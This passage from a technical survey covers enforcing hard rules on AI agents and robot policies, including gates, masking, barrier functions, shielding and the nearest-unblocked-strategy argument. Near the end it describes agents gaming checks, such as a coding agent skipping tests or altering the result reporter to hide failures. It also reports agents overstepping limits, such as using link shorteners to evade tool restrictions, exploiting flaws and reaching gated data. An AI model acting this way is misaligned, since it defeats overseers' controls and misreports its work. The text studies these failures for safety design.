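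A gate controls only the calls that pass through it. Palumbo and colleagues assume that their gate intercepts every consequential action and that the agent can't alter the rules or the gate. The agent's written replies don't pass through a gate on tool calls. Five attacks succeeded against the NOMOS gate on travel tasks, and four of them only required the agent to recommend a particular place to the user, which involves no tool call. General-purpose tools are also hard to cover with rules. Soteria has a rule against the shell command `rm -rf`, which deletes whole folders, but a script can delete the same files without using that command.

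Designers also have to decide what happens when the gate crashes. Reddy and colleagues let the call through, so that a programming error wouldn't block legitimate work. A hard constraint requires blocking the call instead.

Finally, a block can leave the agent with no permitted next step, in which case advice doesn't help. In one of Reddy and colleagues' airline tasks, the same gate kept blocking the agent, and it failed all five times. Two rules can also trap an agent together if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other. NOMOS would not detect this because it checks each rule separately before use. One sensible precaution is a call that no rule ever blocks, such as transferring the customer to a person. Otherwise the agent may loop until it runs out of attempts, and some agents look for a way around the block.

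### A gate is not a constrained argmax

A constrained argmax compares all the permitted options and returns the best one. A gate can only allow or veto a single proposal, so the model has to search again after a veto.

Suppose that the airline's agent has just looked up the reservation and gives these probabilities to its next call:

| Next call | Probability | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| cancel the reservation | 0.70 | no |
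| check for flown flights | 0.15 | yes |
| transfer to a person | 0.10 | yes |
| look up the reservation again | 0.05 | yes |

The constrained argmax is the check for flown flights. With a gate, the outcome depends on how the model responds to a veto. If it samples again from the same probabilities until a call passes, it runs the check half the time, transfers the customer a third of the time, and repeats the lookup a sixth of the time. If it always picks the most probable call and the veto doesn't change its probabilities, it proposes the cancellation forever. In practice, the gate's message changes the probabilities. A message that names the missing check makes the model much more likely to run it, whereas a vague refusal might lead the model to transfer the customer. The gate doesn't rank these outcomes, because they all obey the rules.

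A true argmax over tool calls would need three things. The first is a list of possible calls. The airline has only 14 tools, but their arguments can take many values. The recorded facts often narrow these down. For example, if a customer has three reservations and two payment methods, a refund request can combine them in six ways. The possible texts of an email can't be listed this way, so the system would have to generate some candidates and choose the best of them, which might not be the best possible email.

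It would also need scores that are comparable across calls. The most obvious score, the probability that the model gives to the call's text, is an imperfect measure of how good the call is because it also depends on how the call is written. The same call can appear with its arguments in a different order, which splits its probability, and a long argument adds more tokens, each of which can lower the total. One way to avoid these problems is to show the model the permitted calls as lettered options, as Pauk and Pacheco did with labels, but many closed models don't expose the probabilities this needs.

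Finally, the rules about arguments must be ones a solver can handle. The airline allows at most one travel certificate, one credit card and three gift cards per booking. With a 0–1 variable for each payment method, these limits become three inequalities. An ILP solver can then find the highest-scoring combination that satisfies them, but it can't enforce a rule that an email must be polite, because that rule can't be written as inequalities.

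Even with all of this, the best next call may not lead to the best result. A call can score well but leave no permitted way to finish the task. To avoid that, the system would have to compare whole plans, including the different results each tool might return, and the number of possibilities grows quickly with each step.

Current systems do parts of this. Agent-C comes close because it uses the model's own probabilities to look for a permitted call that is nearly as probable as the best one. But it accepts the first call that passes, without proving that no better one exists. Soteria proves that a plan is permitted but doesn't compare it with other permitted plans.

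MENTOR has an optional version for open models that changes token probabilities directly. It masks a tool's name if every call to that tool would be unsafe, and it raises the probability of calls that would advance the task. The increase is a fixed amount multiplied by a counter, which starts at 1 and goes up each time the agent does something else. Suppose each tool's name is a single token, and the model gives 0.7 to repeating the distance check and 0.3 to booking the flight. With a fixed amount of 0.2, the flight's score becomes 0.5, or 42% after rescaling. If the agent keeps repeating the check, the flight's share rises to 50% the next time, and then to 56%. This moves the task forward but overrides the model's preferences, so the most probable call may no longer be the one the model originally scored highest.

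This version also restricts each argument separately. Two individually acceptable values can still form a forbidden combination, so MENTOR has to check the finished call again. When it finds a violation, its solver searches for argument values that satisfy the rules, without ranking them by the model's scores.

For some narrow decisions, a designer could use a real constrained argmax today. If there are six possible refunds, for example, a program can remove the forbidden ones, have the model score the rest, and make the call with the highest score. The model would still decide when a refund is needed, and a gate would still check everything else it does.

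## Constraining robots and other continuous controllers

A gate checks the name and arguments of a tool call, but a rule for a robot usually concerns where the robot ends up. The trained model that chooses a robot's actions, called a policy, often chooses from a continuous range, such as a speed of 0.37 metres per second, so a program can't list every action and cross out the forbidden ones. Adding a token to a text has one predictable result, but the effect of a motor command depends on the robot's surroundings. The same command may move a robot further on tiles than on carpet. To enforce a rule such as "keep away from the wall", a program needs a model of the dynamics, which predicts the next state from the current state and the action. It also has to look more than one step ahead, because a fast robot can't stop at once.

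### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways to intervene. All three rely on a safety check that may reject some safe actions but must never accept an unsafe one.

- **Masking** removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses.
- **Replacement** lets the policy choose and, if the action fails the check, runs a different one. This can be a fixed fallback, such as braking, or a random safe action.
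- **Projection** runs the safe action closest to the one the policy chose.

If the rule is linear in the action, projection is a small quadratic program:

minimise ‖*u* − *a*‖² over *u*, subject to *Cu* ≤ *c* and *u*_min ≤ *u* ≤ *u*_max

Here *a* is the policy's action, *u* is the action the robot executes, and *C* and *c* express the rule in the current state. The variables can take fractional values, so a solver avoids the branching that an ILP may need and can run at every control step.

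Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall. Its action is a velocity between −1 and 1 m/s, and at its current distance the rule allows at most 0.4 m/s. If the policy outputs 1 m/s, the program minimises (*u* − 1)² subject to *u* ≤ 0.4, and the solution is *u* = 0.4 m/s.

| Method | Policy chooses 1.0 | Policy chooses 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Replacement by stopping | 0 | 0.3 |
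| Replacement at random | anything from −1 to 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Masking by rescaling | 0.4 | 0.12 |

The last row uses Krasowski and colleagues' version of masking for continuous actions. It shrinks the whole range of speeds to a safe range with the same centre, here −0.4 to 0.4, so it also slows actions that were already safe. A policy can learn to compensate if it trains with this mask, but not if the mask is added after training. If the robot has only a few fixed speeds, masking works as it does for tokens.

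Many policies output a normal distribution over actions. If the distribution is equally wide in every direction, projecting its centre is a constrained argmax, because the nearest permitted action is also the most probable permitted one. This does not hold for a policy with two peaks. For example, a robot might be able to pass a pillar on either side, with a rule that forbids the left. Projecting a left turn gives the permitted movement closest to that turn, even if the policy assigns a far higher probability to a right turn.

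### Control barrier functions

The limit of 0.4 m/s can come from a control barrier function, *h*(*s*), which is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. The action must satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*(*s*), with α > 0

This limits how fast *h* can fall, and the limit shrinks to zero as the robot nears the edge of the safe set. Therefore *h*(*t*) ≥ *h*(0)e^(−α*t*), so a robot that starts inside the safe set stays inside it.

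Suppose the robot is 1.0 m from the wall and must stay at least 0.2 m away, so *h* = 0.8 m. Driving toward the wall at speed *u* reduces *h* at the same rate, so the condition becomes *u* ≤ α*h*. With α = 0.5 per second, the speed limit is 0.4 m/s, and it falls to 0.2 m/s when the robot is 0.6 m from the wall.

Many machines have dynamics of the form d*s*/d*t* = *m*(*s*) + *b*(*s*)*u*. The condition is then ∇*h*(*s*)·(*m*(*s*) + *b*(*s*)*u*) ≥ −α*h*(*s*), which is linear in *u*, so it can be a constraint in the quadratic program as it stands.

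The proof assumes that the program updates the action continuously. If it instead holds each speed for *T* seconds and always drives at the limit, each step multiplies *h* by 1 − α*T*. This factor is 0.95 when *T* is 0.1, but −0.5 when *T* is 3, which means the robot crosses the edge before the next update. Finding a suitable *h* is often the hardest part. Krasowski and colleagues note that the computation can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, and that moving obstacles make the task harder.

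### Safe now, with no safe action left

In the wall example, the robot could change speed instantly. Suppose instead that it can brake at no more than 1 m/s² and is 3 m from the wall, moving toward it at 2 m/s. Every half second, a program checks only whether the robot's next position is clear of the wall. The policy can hold the robot's speed for two steps, which brings it to 1 m from the wall. Stopping from 2 m/s takes 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 m, so the robot will hit the wall whatever it does next, even though every action passed the check.

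A precomputed safe set prevents this. It contains only states from which some action keeps the robot in the set, a property called control invariance. Here, the set requires the distance in metres to be at least half the square of the speed. The robot may hold its speed for the first half second, until exactly 2 m remain, and must then brake.

At each step, predictive control searches for a sequence of actions that obeys the constraints and ends in a safe set of states, such as standing still. The robot takes the first action and keeps the rest as a backup in case the next search finds nothing.

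Shielding applies the same idea to rules in temporal logic. It comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), by Alshiekh and colleagues. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error from rewards, and the shield is a separate program that prevents unsafe trials. A standard way to compute one works backwards through a simplified model of the environment:

1. Mark every state that breaks the rule.
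2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until it marks nothing new.

The shield then allows only actions that can't lead to a marked state. In Alshiekh and colleagues' version, the policy ranks several actions and the shield runs the highest-ranked safe one, which is a constrained argmax over that list. If none of the ranked actions is safe, the shield picks a safe one at random from the remaining actions. The shield doesn't depend on how the policy works, so a designer can also add it to a policy that has already been trained.

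The main drawback is that someone has to supply the model, and the method suits only small sets of discrete states. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the first requirement by allowing a range for each transition probability. The rule must hold with a chosen probability in the worst case within those ranges, and the paper proves that the shield permits exactly the policies that meet this standard. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that shields cover only rules that something bad must never happen. As with rules for agents, a rule such as "reach the charger eventually" therefore needs a deadline.

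### Comparing the three interventions

Krasowski and colleagues tested all three interventions on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds each. With any of the three, the system never left the safe set, while the unconstrained policies still did so after training. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward and required the fewest interventions. Penalising the policy for each intervention during training improved the results further.

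Other surveyed studies disagree on how the methods rank. In a driving study, agents learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. In another study, agents using masking reached the goal less often, perhaps because they had only three actions to choose from. In a study of power systems, a fixed fallback did better than random safe actions.

Most of these policies learned with the intervention in place, so the rankings may not apply to a policy that is already trained. Random replacement, for instance, helps a policy explore, which is useful only during training. In the tests of frozen robot policies below, the order was reversed, and masking did better than replacement.

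### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) extends temporal logic to measured quantities and explicit time limits. For example, F[0,60](at charger) means the robot must reach the charger within 60 time steps.

STL also gives each trajectory a robustness score, which measures by how much it obeys or breaks the rule. A basic condition scores its margin, "always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. Suppose a robot must always stay more than 0.5 m from some stairs and eventually come within 0.3 m of a charger:

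| Margin in metres | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from stairs − 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 (smallest) |
| 0.3 − distance from charger | −1.7 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 (largest) |

Joining two rules with "and" takes the smaller score, here −0.1, so the trajectory breaks the combined rule by 10 cm.

### Constraining pretrained robot policies

Some recent policies take camera images and an instruction such as "find a mug" and assign probabilities to a fixed set of small movements. Adding a rule to the instruction does not reliably make the policy follow it. According to *STeP* (2026), the learned policy SmolVLA often completed its task while violating extra requirements.

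*SafeDec* (Kapoor, Ganlath and colleagues, 2025) enforces STL rules on such policies without retraining them. For each possible movement, a simple model of a wheeled robot predicts the next position, and the resulting path gets a robustness score *r* under the rule. The hard version masks every movement that would break the rule. The soft version adds β·exp(α*r*) to the movement's logit, where α and β are settings.

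Suppose driving forward has a logit of 2 and *r* = −0.2, while turning has a logit of 1 and *r* = 0.5. The policy drives forward 73% of the time. With α = 1, the soft version reduces this to 54% if β = 1 and to 0.07% if β = 10. The probability never reaches zero, so the soft version doesn't enforce a hard constraint.

Kapoor and colleagues tested three policies in simulated homes, with 200 episodes per setting. The replacement method ran a default movement, such as turning on the spot, whenever the policy's action would have broken the rule. Each cell gives the percentage of episodes that obeyed the rule, then the percentage that completed the task, averaged over the three policies.

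| Method | Avoid certain regions | Region 1 before region 2 | Never re-enter a region |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 74.8 / 82.3 | 73.0 / 80.7 | 82.7 / 79.8 |
| Replacement | 100 / 75.3 | 100 / 68.8 | 100 / 69.7 |
| Hard masking | 100 / 77.3 | 100 / 72.0 | 100 / 72.3 |
| Soft version | 87.8 / 80.7 | 91.7 / 77.5 | 95.3 / 77.2 |

Masking completed more tasks than replacement in all nine combinations of policy and rule, by 0.5 to 5 points, because it still follows the policy's preferences among the safe movements. It lowered task success compared with no constraint, but the unconstrained success rate includes runs that broke the rule. For the first rule, at most 74.8% of unconstrained runs can have both obeyed it and completed the task, so masking produced more runs that did both.

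SafeDec predicts only one step ahead, so it can't check whether a robot will reach its charger in time. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (Yüksel and Aksaray, 2026) handles deadlines and sequences with a backup policy trained only to satisfy the rule. The method simulates each movement and then follows the backup policy until the deadline. It masks movements whose simulated paths break the rule and rescales the remaining probabilities. Yüksel and Aksaray prove that this is the smallest change to the robot policy's distribution, measured by KL divergence, that leaves only movements with a continuation that satisfies the rule.

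In one test, a robot had to find an alarm clock in a house with one in the bedroom and another in the bathroom. Without a rule, it went to the bedroom. With a rule to dock at the charger within 150 steps and stay out of the bedroom, it docked first and then found the clock in the bathroom.

In a second test, the robot had to find a laptop while visiting three regions within 180 steps and avoiding two others. The table shows how often each policy found the laptop in 200 runs.

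| Policy | No constraint | First backup policy | Second backup policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC | 81.5% | 71.5% | 59.0% |
| PoliFormer | 100% | 97.5% | 85.0% |
| FLaRe | 100% | 99.0% | 95.5% |

Every constrained run obeyed the rule, while the unconstrained runs all broke it, as expected, because those policies had no information about the three regions. The second backup policy reduced success more, probably because it could satisfy the rule after fewer of the possible movements. SPOC, which learned only by imitating demonstrations, had the largest drop in success, perhaps because the detours took it into unfamiliar situations.

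### Choosing among sampled movements

Masking can't be used with policies that generate continuous movements directly. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026) instead sample several short action sequences and run the best. A learned predictor estimates which event, such as a light turning on, will follow each sequence. An automaton tracks progress through the instruction, and states closer to completion have higher values.

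Suppose the current state has a value of 0.25 and the next state has a value of 0.5. A sequence with an 80% chance of advancing scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45, while one with a 30% chance scores 0.325. The robot runs the first sequence, and the process starts again. Robustness would help little here, because "the light is on" has the same score in every state where the light is off, however close the arm is to the switch.

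In a simple navigation task, the policy was trained only on single-goal demonstrations, yet it followed every tested instruction with up to five goals. On six complex instructions for a simulated robot arm, such as working a switch and a drawer in a given order, it succeeded 94.3% of the time on average. In all five trials with a real arm, it repeatedly poured into one bowl and then the other.

For rules with a measurable margin, such as keeping the gripper open, the method can also adjust the chosen sequence to increase its predicted robustness. On three such tasks, this raised the share of runs that completed the task and obeyed the rule from 14% to 92.7%. The method can't guarantee that a run will do either, because it looks only one event ahead and can choose only from the sequences it sampled.

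### Dead ends for a particular policy

*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correction missing from token masking also applies to robot control. The correction is based on the probability that the policy will go on to complete the task safely after an action. If that probability is zero, the action is a dead end for this policy, even if another controller could still complete the task safely.

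When adapted to tasks that include fetching objects, SafeDec's soft version reduced a measure of unsafe events, but task success fell by 3.5 to 20.3 points, far more than in Kapoor and colleagues' tests. Part of the apparent safety gain came from shorter episodes, since a robot that stops early has fewer chances to hit something.

Their own method reconsiders the policy's action only in certain cases, such as when the policy repeats a move that has just failed. Across six settings, this reduced the measure of unsafe events by 1.9% to 57.5%, and success fell by at most 2.5 points. They also tried simulating four continuations of up to three actions each, once per episode. Completions without any unsafe event rose from 27.9% to 30.2%, only four more episodes out of 172. Neither version enforces a hard constraint.

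### What the guarantees assume

A safety proof applies to the model of the dynamics, so it holds for the robot only if the model covers everything the robot might do. Yüksel and Aksaray assume that the model is exact. When Kapoor and colleagues added random errors of about 1 cm and 1 degree per step, the share of episodes that obeyed the rules fell slightly, even with hard masking. A designer can instead allow for the worst error within known bounds. If the robot by the wall might be 0.15 m closer than it measures, *h* falls from 0.8 to 0.65 and the speed limit from 0.4 to 0.325 m/s. If it might also move 0.05 m/s faster than commanded, the limit falls to 0.275 m/s.

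Perception has to be correct too. SafeDec needs the robot's position and the coordinates of the forbidden regions, and it can't keep the robot out of a region that is missing from the map.

Finally, a safe action must always exist. An indoor robot can safely turn on the spot because this doesn't change its position, but a drone can't simply switch off its motors. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Logic-VLA* that when barrier functions change over time, it is hard to guarantee that a permitted action will exist at every later step. They instead train the policy to take STL rules as input. This raised the share of simulated drone flights that obeyed the rules by 24.8 to 40.7 percentage points, but it doesn't guarantee that any single flight will obey them.

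People and other vehicles can also leave a controller with no safe action. No controller can prevent someone from walking into a stationary robot, so designers often require only that the robot not cause a collision.

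## When the rules and the model's learned preferences conflict

A hard constraint usually acts on a model that has already learned what people prefer. Developers of language models collect comparisons between pairs of replies and train a reward model to predict which reply people will choose. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its replies earn a higher reward. Sometimes a rule forbids the reply with the highest reward. The system's response then depends on how the model ranks the remaining replies.

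### What a rule does to a trained distribution

A reward model is unreliable on text unlike the text it learned from, so training also limits how far the language model moves from a reference model, usually a copy saved before this stage. For a given input, let π(*y*) be the probability of output *y*, *r*(*y*) its reward and π_ref(*y*) its probability under the reference model. Training maximises

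*J*(π) = Σ π(*y*) *r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*))

The second sum is the KL divergence from the reference model, and β > 0 sets how much each unit of divergence costs. The best π follows in four steps:

1. Let *Z* = Σ π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β), and let π\*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β)/*Z*, which sums to one.
2. Taking logarithms gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) + β log *Z*.
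3. Substituting this into the objective gives *J*(π) = β log *Z* − β KL(π‖π\*).
4. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at π = π\*.

Now add a hard constraint, so that π(*y*) must be zero outside the feasible set *F*. Let *a* be the total probability that π\* gives to *F*, and let π_F be π\* restricted to *F* and divided by *a*. For any π that obeys the rule, the identity from the discussion of GUARD gives

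KL(π‖π\*) = KL(π‖π_F) − log *a*

Since *a* doesn't depend on π, the best permitted choice is π_F. It is proportional to π_ref(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/β) inside the feasible set and zero outside it, so it is exactly the trained model's distribution conditioned on the feasible set. Applying the rule after training therefore gives the same result as training with the rule from the start, if training reaches its optimum and the system conditions exactly.

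Training in practice stops short of the optimum, but a weaker result holds however well the model is trained. Kim and colleagues note that the exact conditional distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the model of any distribution the rules permit.

Suppose a shop's assistant answers a complaint about a late parcel, with β = 1, and a rule forbids refunds that nobody has approved.

| Reply | Reference model | Reward | After training | With the rule |
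|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund at once | 20% | 3 | 53% | 0% |
| Voucher | 30% | 2 | 29% | 62% |
| Apology only | 50% | 1 | 18% | 38% |

The voucher is 1.63 times as probable as the apology with or without the rule, because conditioning divides both probabilities by the same number. Token masking can change this order because it divides each text's probability by a different number. This is how `xb` became more probable than `ya` in the toy model.

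The rule preserves the trained model's ordering of the responses that remain, which depends on both the reward and the reference model's probabilities. At β = 3, the apology would be more probable than the voucher despite having a lower reward, and the rule would preserve that order too.

A soft constraint with penalty ρ multiplies the weight of a forbidden reply by exp(−ρ/β). With ρ = 3, the assistant would still refund immediately in 5% of replies. With ρ = 10, it would do so in about one reply in 20,000. No finite penalty reduces the rate to zero.

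### The price of a rule

The loss from a rule is the best score without it minus the best score with it. In the earlier example with two entities and one relation, the loss was 0.20. For a sampled distribution, the loss is *J*(π\*) − *J*(π_F) = −β log *a*. The assistant gives permitted replies 47% of its probability, so the loss is 0.75. As β approaches zero, the model concentrates on the reply with the highest reward, and the loss approaches the difference in reward between the refund and the voucher, which is 1.

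If every violation counts equally, a soft rule starts to act like a hard one when its penalty reaches the difference in score between the model's top output and the best output the rule allows. If some outputs break the rule more badly than others, the penalty has to exceed the largest value of (*f*(*y*) − *f*(*y*_c))/*d*(*y*) among the forbidden outputs, where *f* is the model's score, *y*_c is the constrained argmax and *d* measures the violation.

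Lagrange multipliers are related to the price through the bound *D*(*u*). Write the rule as *g*(*y*) ≤ 0, and suppose a multiplier *u* certifies *y*_c as optimal, so that *D*(*u*) = *f*(*y*_c). Because *D*(*u*) is a maximum over all outputs, it is at least *f*(*y*_free) − *u* *g*(*y*_free), where *y*_free is the best output without the rule. Rearranging gives

*u* ≥ (*f*(*y*_free) − *f*(*y*_c)) / *g*(*y*_free)

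A multiplier that certifies an answer must therefore be at least the score lost by enforcing the rule, divided by the amount by which the unconstrained optimum breaks it. The multiplier of 0.3 in the earlier example meets this condition, since enforcing the rule lowered the score by 0.20 and the unconstrained optimum broke the rule by one unit. With the three overlapping names, no multiplier certifies the answer, but the loss can still be calculated. Choosing all three scores 13 and the best permitted choice scores 5, so the loss is 8. In a linear program, a multiplier of 0.1 on a 50-word limit means that slightly loosening the limit raises the best score by about 0.1 per word.

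When there are several rules, the loss from one rule is how much the best score rises when the designer drops that rule and keeps the others. These losses don't add up to the loss from the whole set. If two rules forbid the same high-scoring output, dropping either one alone changes nothing, so each has a loss of zero, even though together they may lower the best score a great deal.

### Monitoring the price

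A system can record how much the rule conflicts with the model's preferences on each request. With a solver, the designer can solve the problem with and without the rule and compare the results. With a filter, the share of first drafts that pass estimates *a*, the probability that an unconstrained draft satisfies the rule. With masking, the decoder records how much probability the mask leaves in place at each step and multiplies these figures over the whole text. The average of these products over many masked samples also estimates *a*. In the toy model, *a* is 0.60 × 0.167 + 0.40 × 0.875 = 0.45. The masking estimate can be poor if a few rarely sampled texts hold most of the permitted probability.

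Someone should read both outputs for the requests where the scorer rates a forbidden output furthest above the allowed one. If the forbidden output was right, the rule is too strict. This check would catch the airline rule that blocked permitted upgrades, as well as references whose correct labels break the punctuation rule. If the forbidden output was bad, the scorer is at fault, and the rule is hiding the fault on the requests it covers.

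A rule that has no effect on any request is also worth checking. The model may have learned the rule, or the rule may be broken. The email rule in NOMOS, for example, blocked nothing because it read an argument the tool didn't have.

The drop in score from enforcing a rule is measured in the scorer's own units, so it is hard to compare between models, and miscalibration distorts it. It also can't reveal a mistake that the rule and the scorer share. If the rule permits a harmful output and the scorer ranks it first, the drop is zero.

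### Hard rules, penalties and ranked priorities

Suppose the shop adds a second rule, that replies must fit in a 160-character text message, and the assistant picks the reply with the highest score.

| Reply | Score | Rule it breaks | Score with penalties of 4 (approval) and 2 (length) | Score with penalties of 6 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund at once | 10 | approval | 6 | 4 |
| Full explanation | 7 | length | 5 | 5 |
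| Short apology | 4 | none | 4 | 4 |

If both rules are hard, the assistant sends the short apology. With the lighter penalties it chooses the refund, and with the heavier ones the explanation. It also sends the apology if the priorities are ranked with approval first, length second and the score last.

Ranked priorities differ from hard rules when no reply obeys every rule. If another rule excludes the short apology, two hard rules leave the assistant with no reply, while ranked priorities select the explanation. The heavier penalties also select the explanation here, but their result depends on the scores. If a customer's refund scores 14, it wins again with 8 points after the penalty, although ranked priorities would still exclude it. A penalty that worked on the test requests can therefore fail when the scores are more widely spread.

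The shop would probably do best with a mixture of a hard rule for approval and a penalty of 2 for length. The assistant would then choose the explanation, which tells the customer how to claim, and it could not pay out without approval, however high that option scored.

### The closest permitted substitute

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, argued that forbidding bad results one by one may only move a system to similar results that nobody has forbidden. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with a story about an AI whose goal is human happiness. Its programmers notice that it plans to give people heroin, so they penalize this. As the system becomes more capable, it finds cocaine, then drugs that aren't on any list. When the programmers forbid it to administer drugs at all, it considers paying people to do so. They forbid that too, and it plans an advertising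 campaign to persuade people to take drugs voluntarily. Eventually the system can prevent further edits, and it finds a way to make human brains produce their own opiates.

The formal version follows the same loop. The system's preferences *U*ᵢ have an optimum *X*ᵢ that people dislike. They add a penalty *P*ᵢ that covers *X*ᵢ, and the behaviour looks acceptable until the set of available options grows. The new optimum is then an option very close to *X*ᵢ that just avoids *P*ᵢ. An earlier wording in the revision history on LessWrong, a discussion site, applies the argument to outright prohibitions as well as penalties. It also stresses that the system need not secretly like the forbidden feature, because removing the top-ranked option is enough to promote the next one.

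The argument applies only under three conditions. The system must search for options that meet some criterion, the domain must be too rich for anyone to list every option similar to a forbidden one, and the criterion must not fully capture what people value. Noughts and crosses doesn't meet the second condition, since a designer who forbids the centre square can check that no other square is nearly equivalent to it. Chess doesn't meet the third, because a program can identify a win exactly. Arbital also gives the example of people who obey the letter of a new law while continuing almost as before.

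As the derivation above shows, exact conditioning keeps the learned order of the permitted outputs. Designers want this when the scorer is good, but if the scorer favours a forbidden result, exact conditioning also keeps permitted substitutes for that result at the top of the ranking.

Suppose a coding agent was rewarded in training whenever no tests failed, and it now faces a bug that is hard to fix. The table gives invented probabilities for its next action with no rule and under each of two rules.

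| Action | No rule | "Never delete a test" | "Every original test must run unchanged and report its result" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the failing tests | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Mark them to be skipped | 30% | 60% | 0% |
| Alter the program that reports results | 12% | 24% | 0% |
| Repair the code | 6% | 12% | 75% |
| Report that the repair failed | 2% | 4% | 25% |

Under the first rule, a constrained argmax always skips the tests. Sampling still hides the failures 84% of the time, compared with 92% before, although no output breaks the rule. The log probability of the model's top choice falls by only log(50/30) = 0.51 under the first rule, compared with log(50/6) = 2.12 under the second. A small drop can mean that the model has a close substitute for the banned action, so the person reading the log has to check what the agent did instead.

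### Replies to the argument

The second rule in the table covers an effect instead of a named action. Soteria's rule against `rm -rf` would benefit from the same change, because a check that compares the files before and after a trial run would also catch a script that deletes them. Robot rules already cover effects when they forbid a region of the floor, whatever motor command leads there. The difficulty is measuring the effect. Yudkowsky's programmers also broaden their rule, to cover anyone who gives people drugs against their will, and the system turns to persuasion. Rules over effects are most useful where a program can observe the whole effect, as with files, payments and positions.

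Yudkowsky proposes listing what the system may do, so that anything not on the list is forbidden by default. The coding agent might be allowed to edit only the program's own source files, run the tests and write a report. This excludes every substitute in the table and many that nobody thought of. But it also blocks legitimate actions missing from the list, and a broad entry can still allow a substitute. For example, an agent that may edit source code could write a function that returns the expected answers for the test inputs and wrong answers for all others.

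Weaker optimisation (a larger β) limits how strongly the model can favour a substitute. If every reward lies between 0 and *R*, training with the objective above can make an output at most exp(*R*/β) times as probable as it was under the reference model. With *R* = 10 and β = 1, the limit is about 22,000, so a trick that the reference model would use once in a million attempts could appear in about 2% of them. With β = 5, the limit is 7.4. Conditioning on a rule can raise this limit further, but at most doubles it if the reference model obeys the rule at least half the time. A larger β also loses some useful improvement and offers little protection against a trick that the reference model already uses often.

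The remaining option is to correct the model's preferences. If the agent's reward counted a skipped or missing test as a failure, the agent would gain nothing by deleting tests and would have no reason to look for substitutes. Arbital accepts that a system that fully understood what people value would need only one instruction, but doubts that a few patches or labelled examples could convey those values.

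In a comment on the Arbital page, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, agrees that maximising a goal while excluding some bad solutions "looks totally doomed". But he argues that sensible developers would not build such a system, so the problem counts against one kind of design and may not affect others. Yudkowsky replies that the alternatives may lead back to the same problem. Christiano has proposed agents that choose actions by how much an overseer would approve of them, and Yudkowsky expects that these too will maximise something over a rich set of options once someone fills in the details.

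They disagree about how a future system will choose its actions. Designers who use a constrained argmax have already settled that question, because their system always picks the highest-scoring output that the constraints allow. These designers still need to consider how rich the output space is and how good the scorer is. If a program labels names and relations, its set of labels is small and fixed, so a designer can inspect the outputs most similar to a forbidden one. A designer can't do the same for an agent with a shell and a web browser, because there is no such list of its possible actions.

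### Anthropic's account of October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) provides some evidence from current agents, in four categories: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting real forms that the model should have left alone, reaching data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around limits in a web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

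According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it couldn't finish the task as given. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. The use of link shorteners comes closest to Yudkowsky's pattern. The tool limited the length of web addresses, partly to block attacks, and the models used short links that led to the same pages. These links complied with the limit but had the effect it was meant to prevent.

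The account supports the claim that a blocked agent may look for another route. It gives less support to the claim that the agent was maximising a fixed preference and moved to the nearest alternative. Some of the obstacles were broken tools or written instructions, which differ from an enforced rule. At least one case, a false tip to the police, doesn't seem to have been a workaround. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic interpreted the tip as example content the model was producing for a practice task. According to the Russian news report *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026), Anthropic also cautions that a model's explanations can't reliably establish its motives. The account is a collection of cases, so it can't show how often agents work around restrictions. To test the argument, researchers would need to compare matched runs with and without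 a restriction and count how often the agent stopped, found a harmless alternative or reached the forbidden result another way.

Anthropic's response combined several of the remedies above. It cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards work, and it added measures to detect and block such behaviour. These measures blocked every reported case, but testing them on known cases can't show how they would handle a new substitute. Anthropic is also fixing or removing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. It warned that alignment training alone may not be enough.

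In the table for the coding agent, reporting failure has a probability of only 2% without a rule. If training doesn't reward stopping, most of the probability that a rule removes will go to other ways of appearing to finish. A designer who adds restrictions should therefore check that the agent can stop and that training rewarded it for stopping on impossible tasks.

### Training under the constraint

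Training a model under a restriction can teach it either to evade the restriction or to work well within it, depending on the reward. In *GrammarRL*, Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) aimed for the second result by training models under a grammar mask. In their illustration, the grammar excludes the model's preferred words, "great" and "huge". Greedy masking selects "real" instead and ends with "real disaster", which is valid but wrong. After training, the model writes "major success".

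The method needs inputs but no correct answers:

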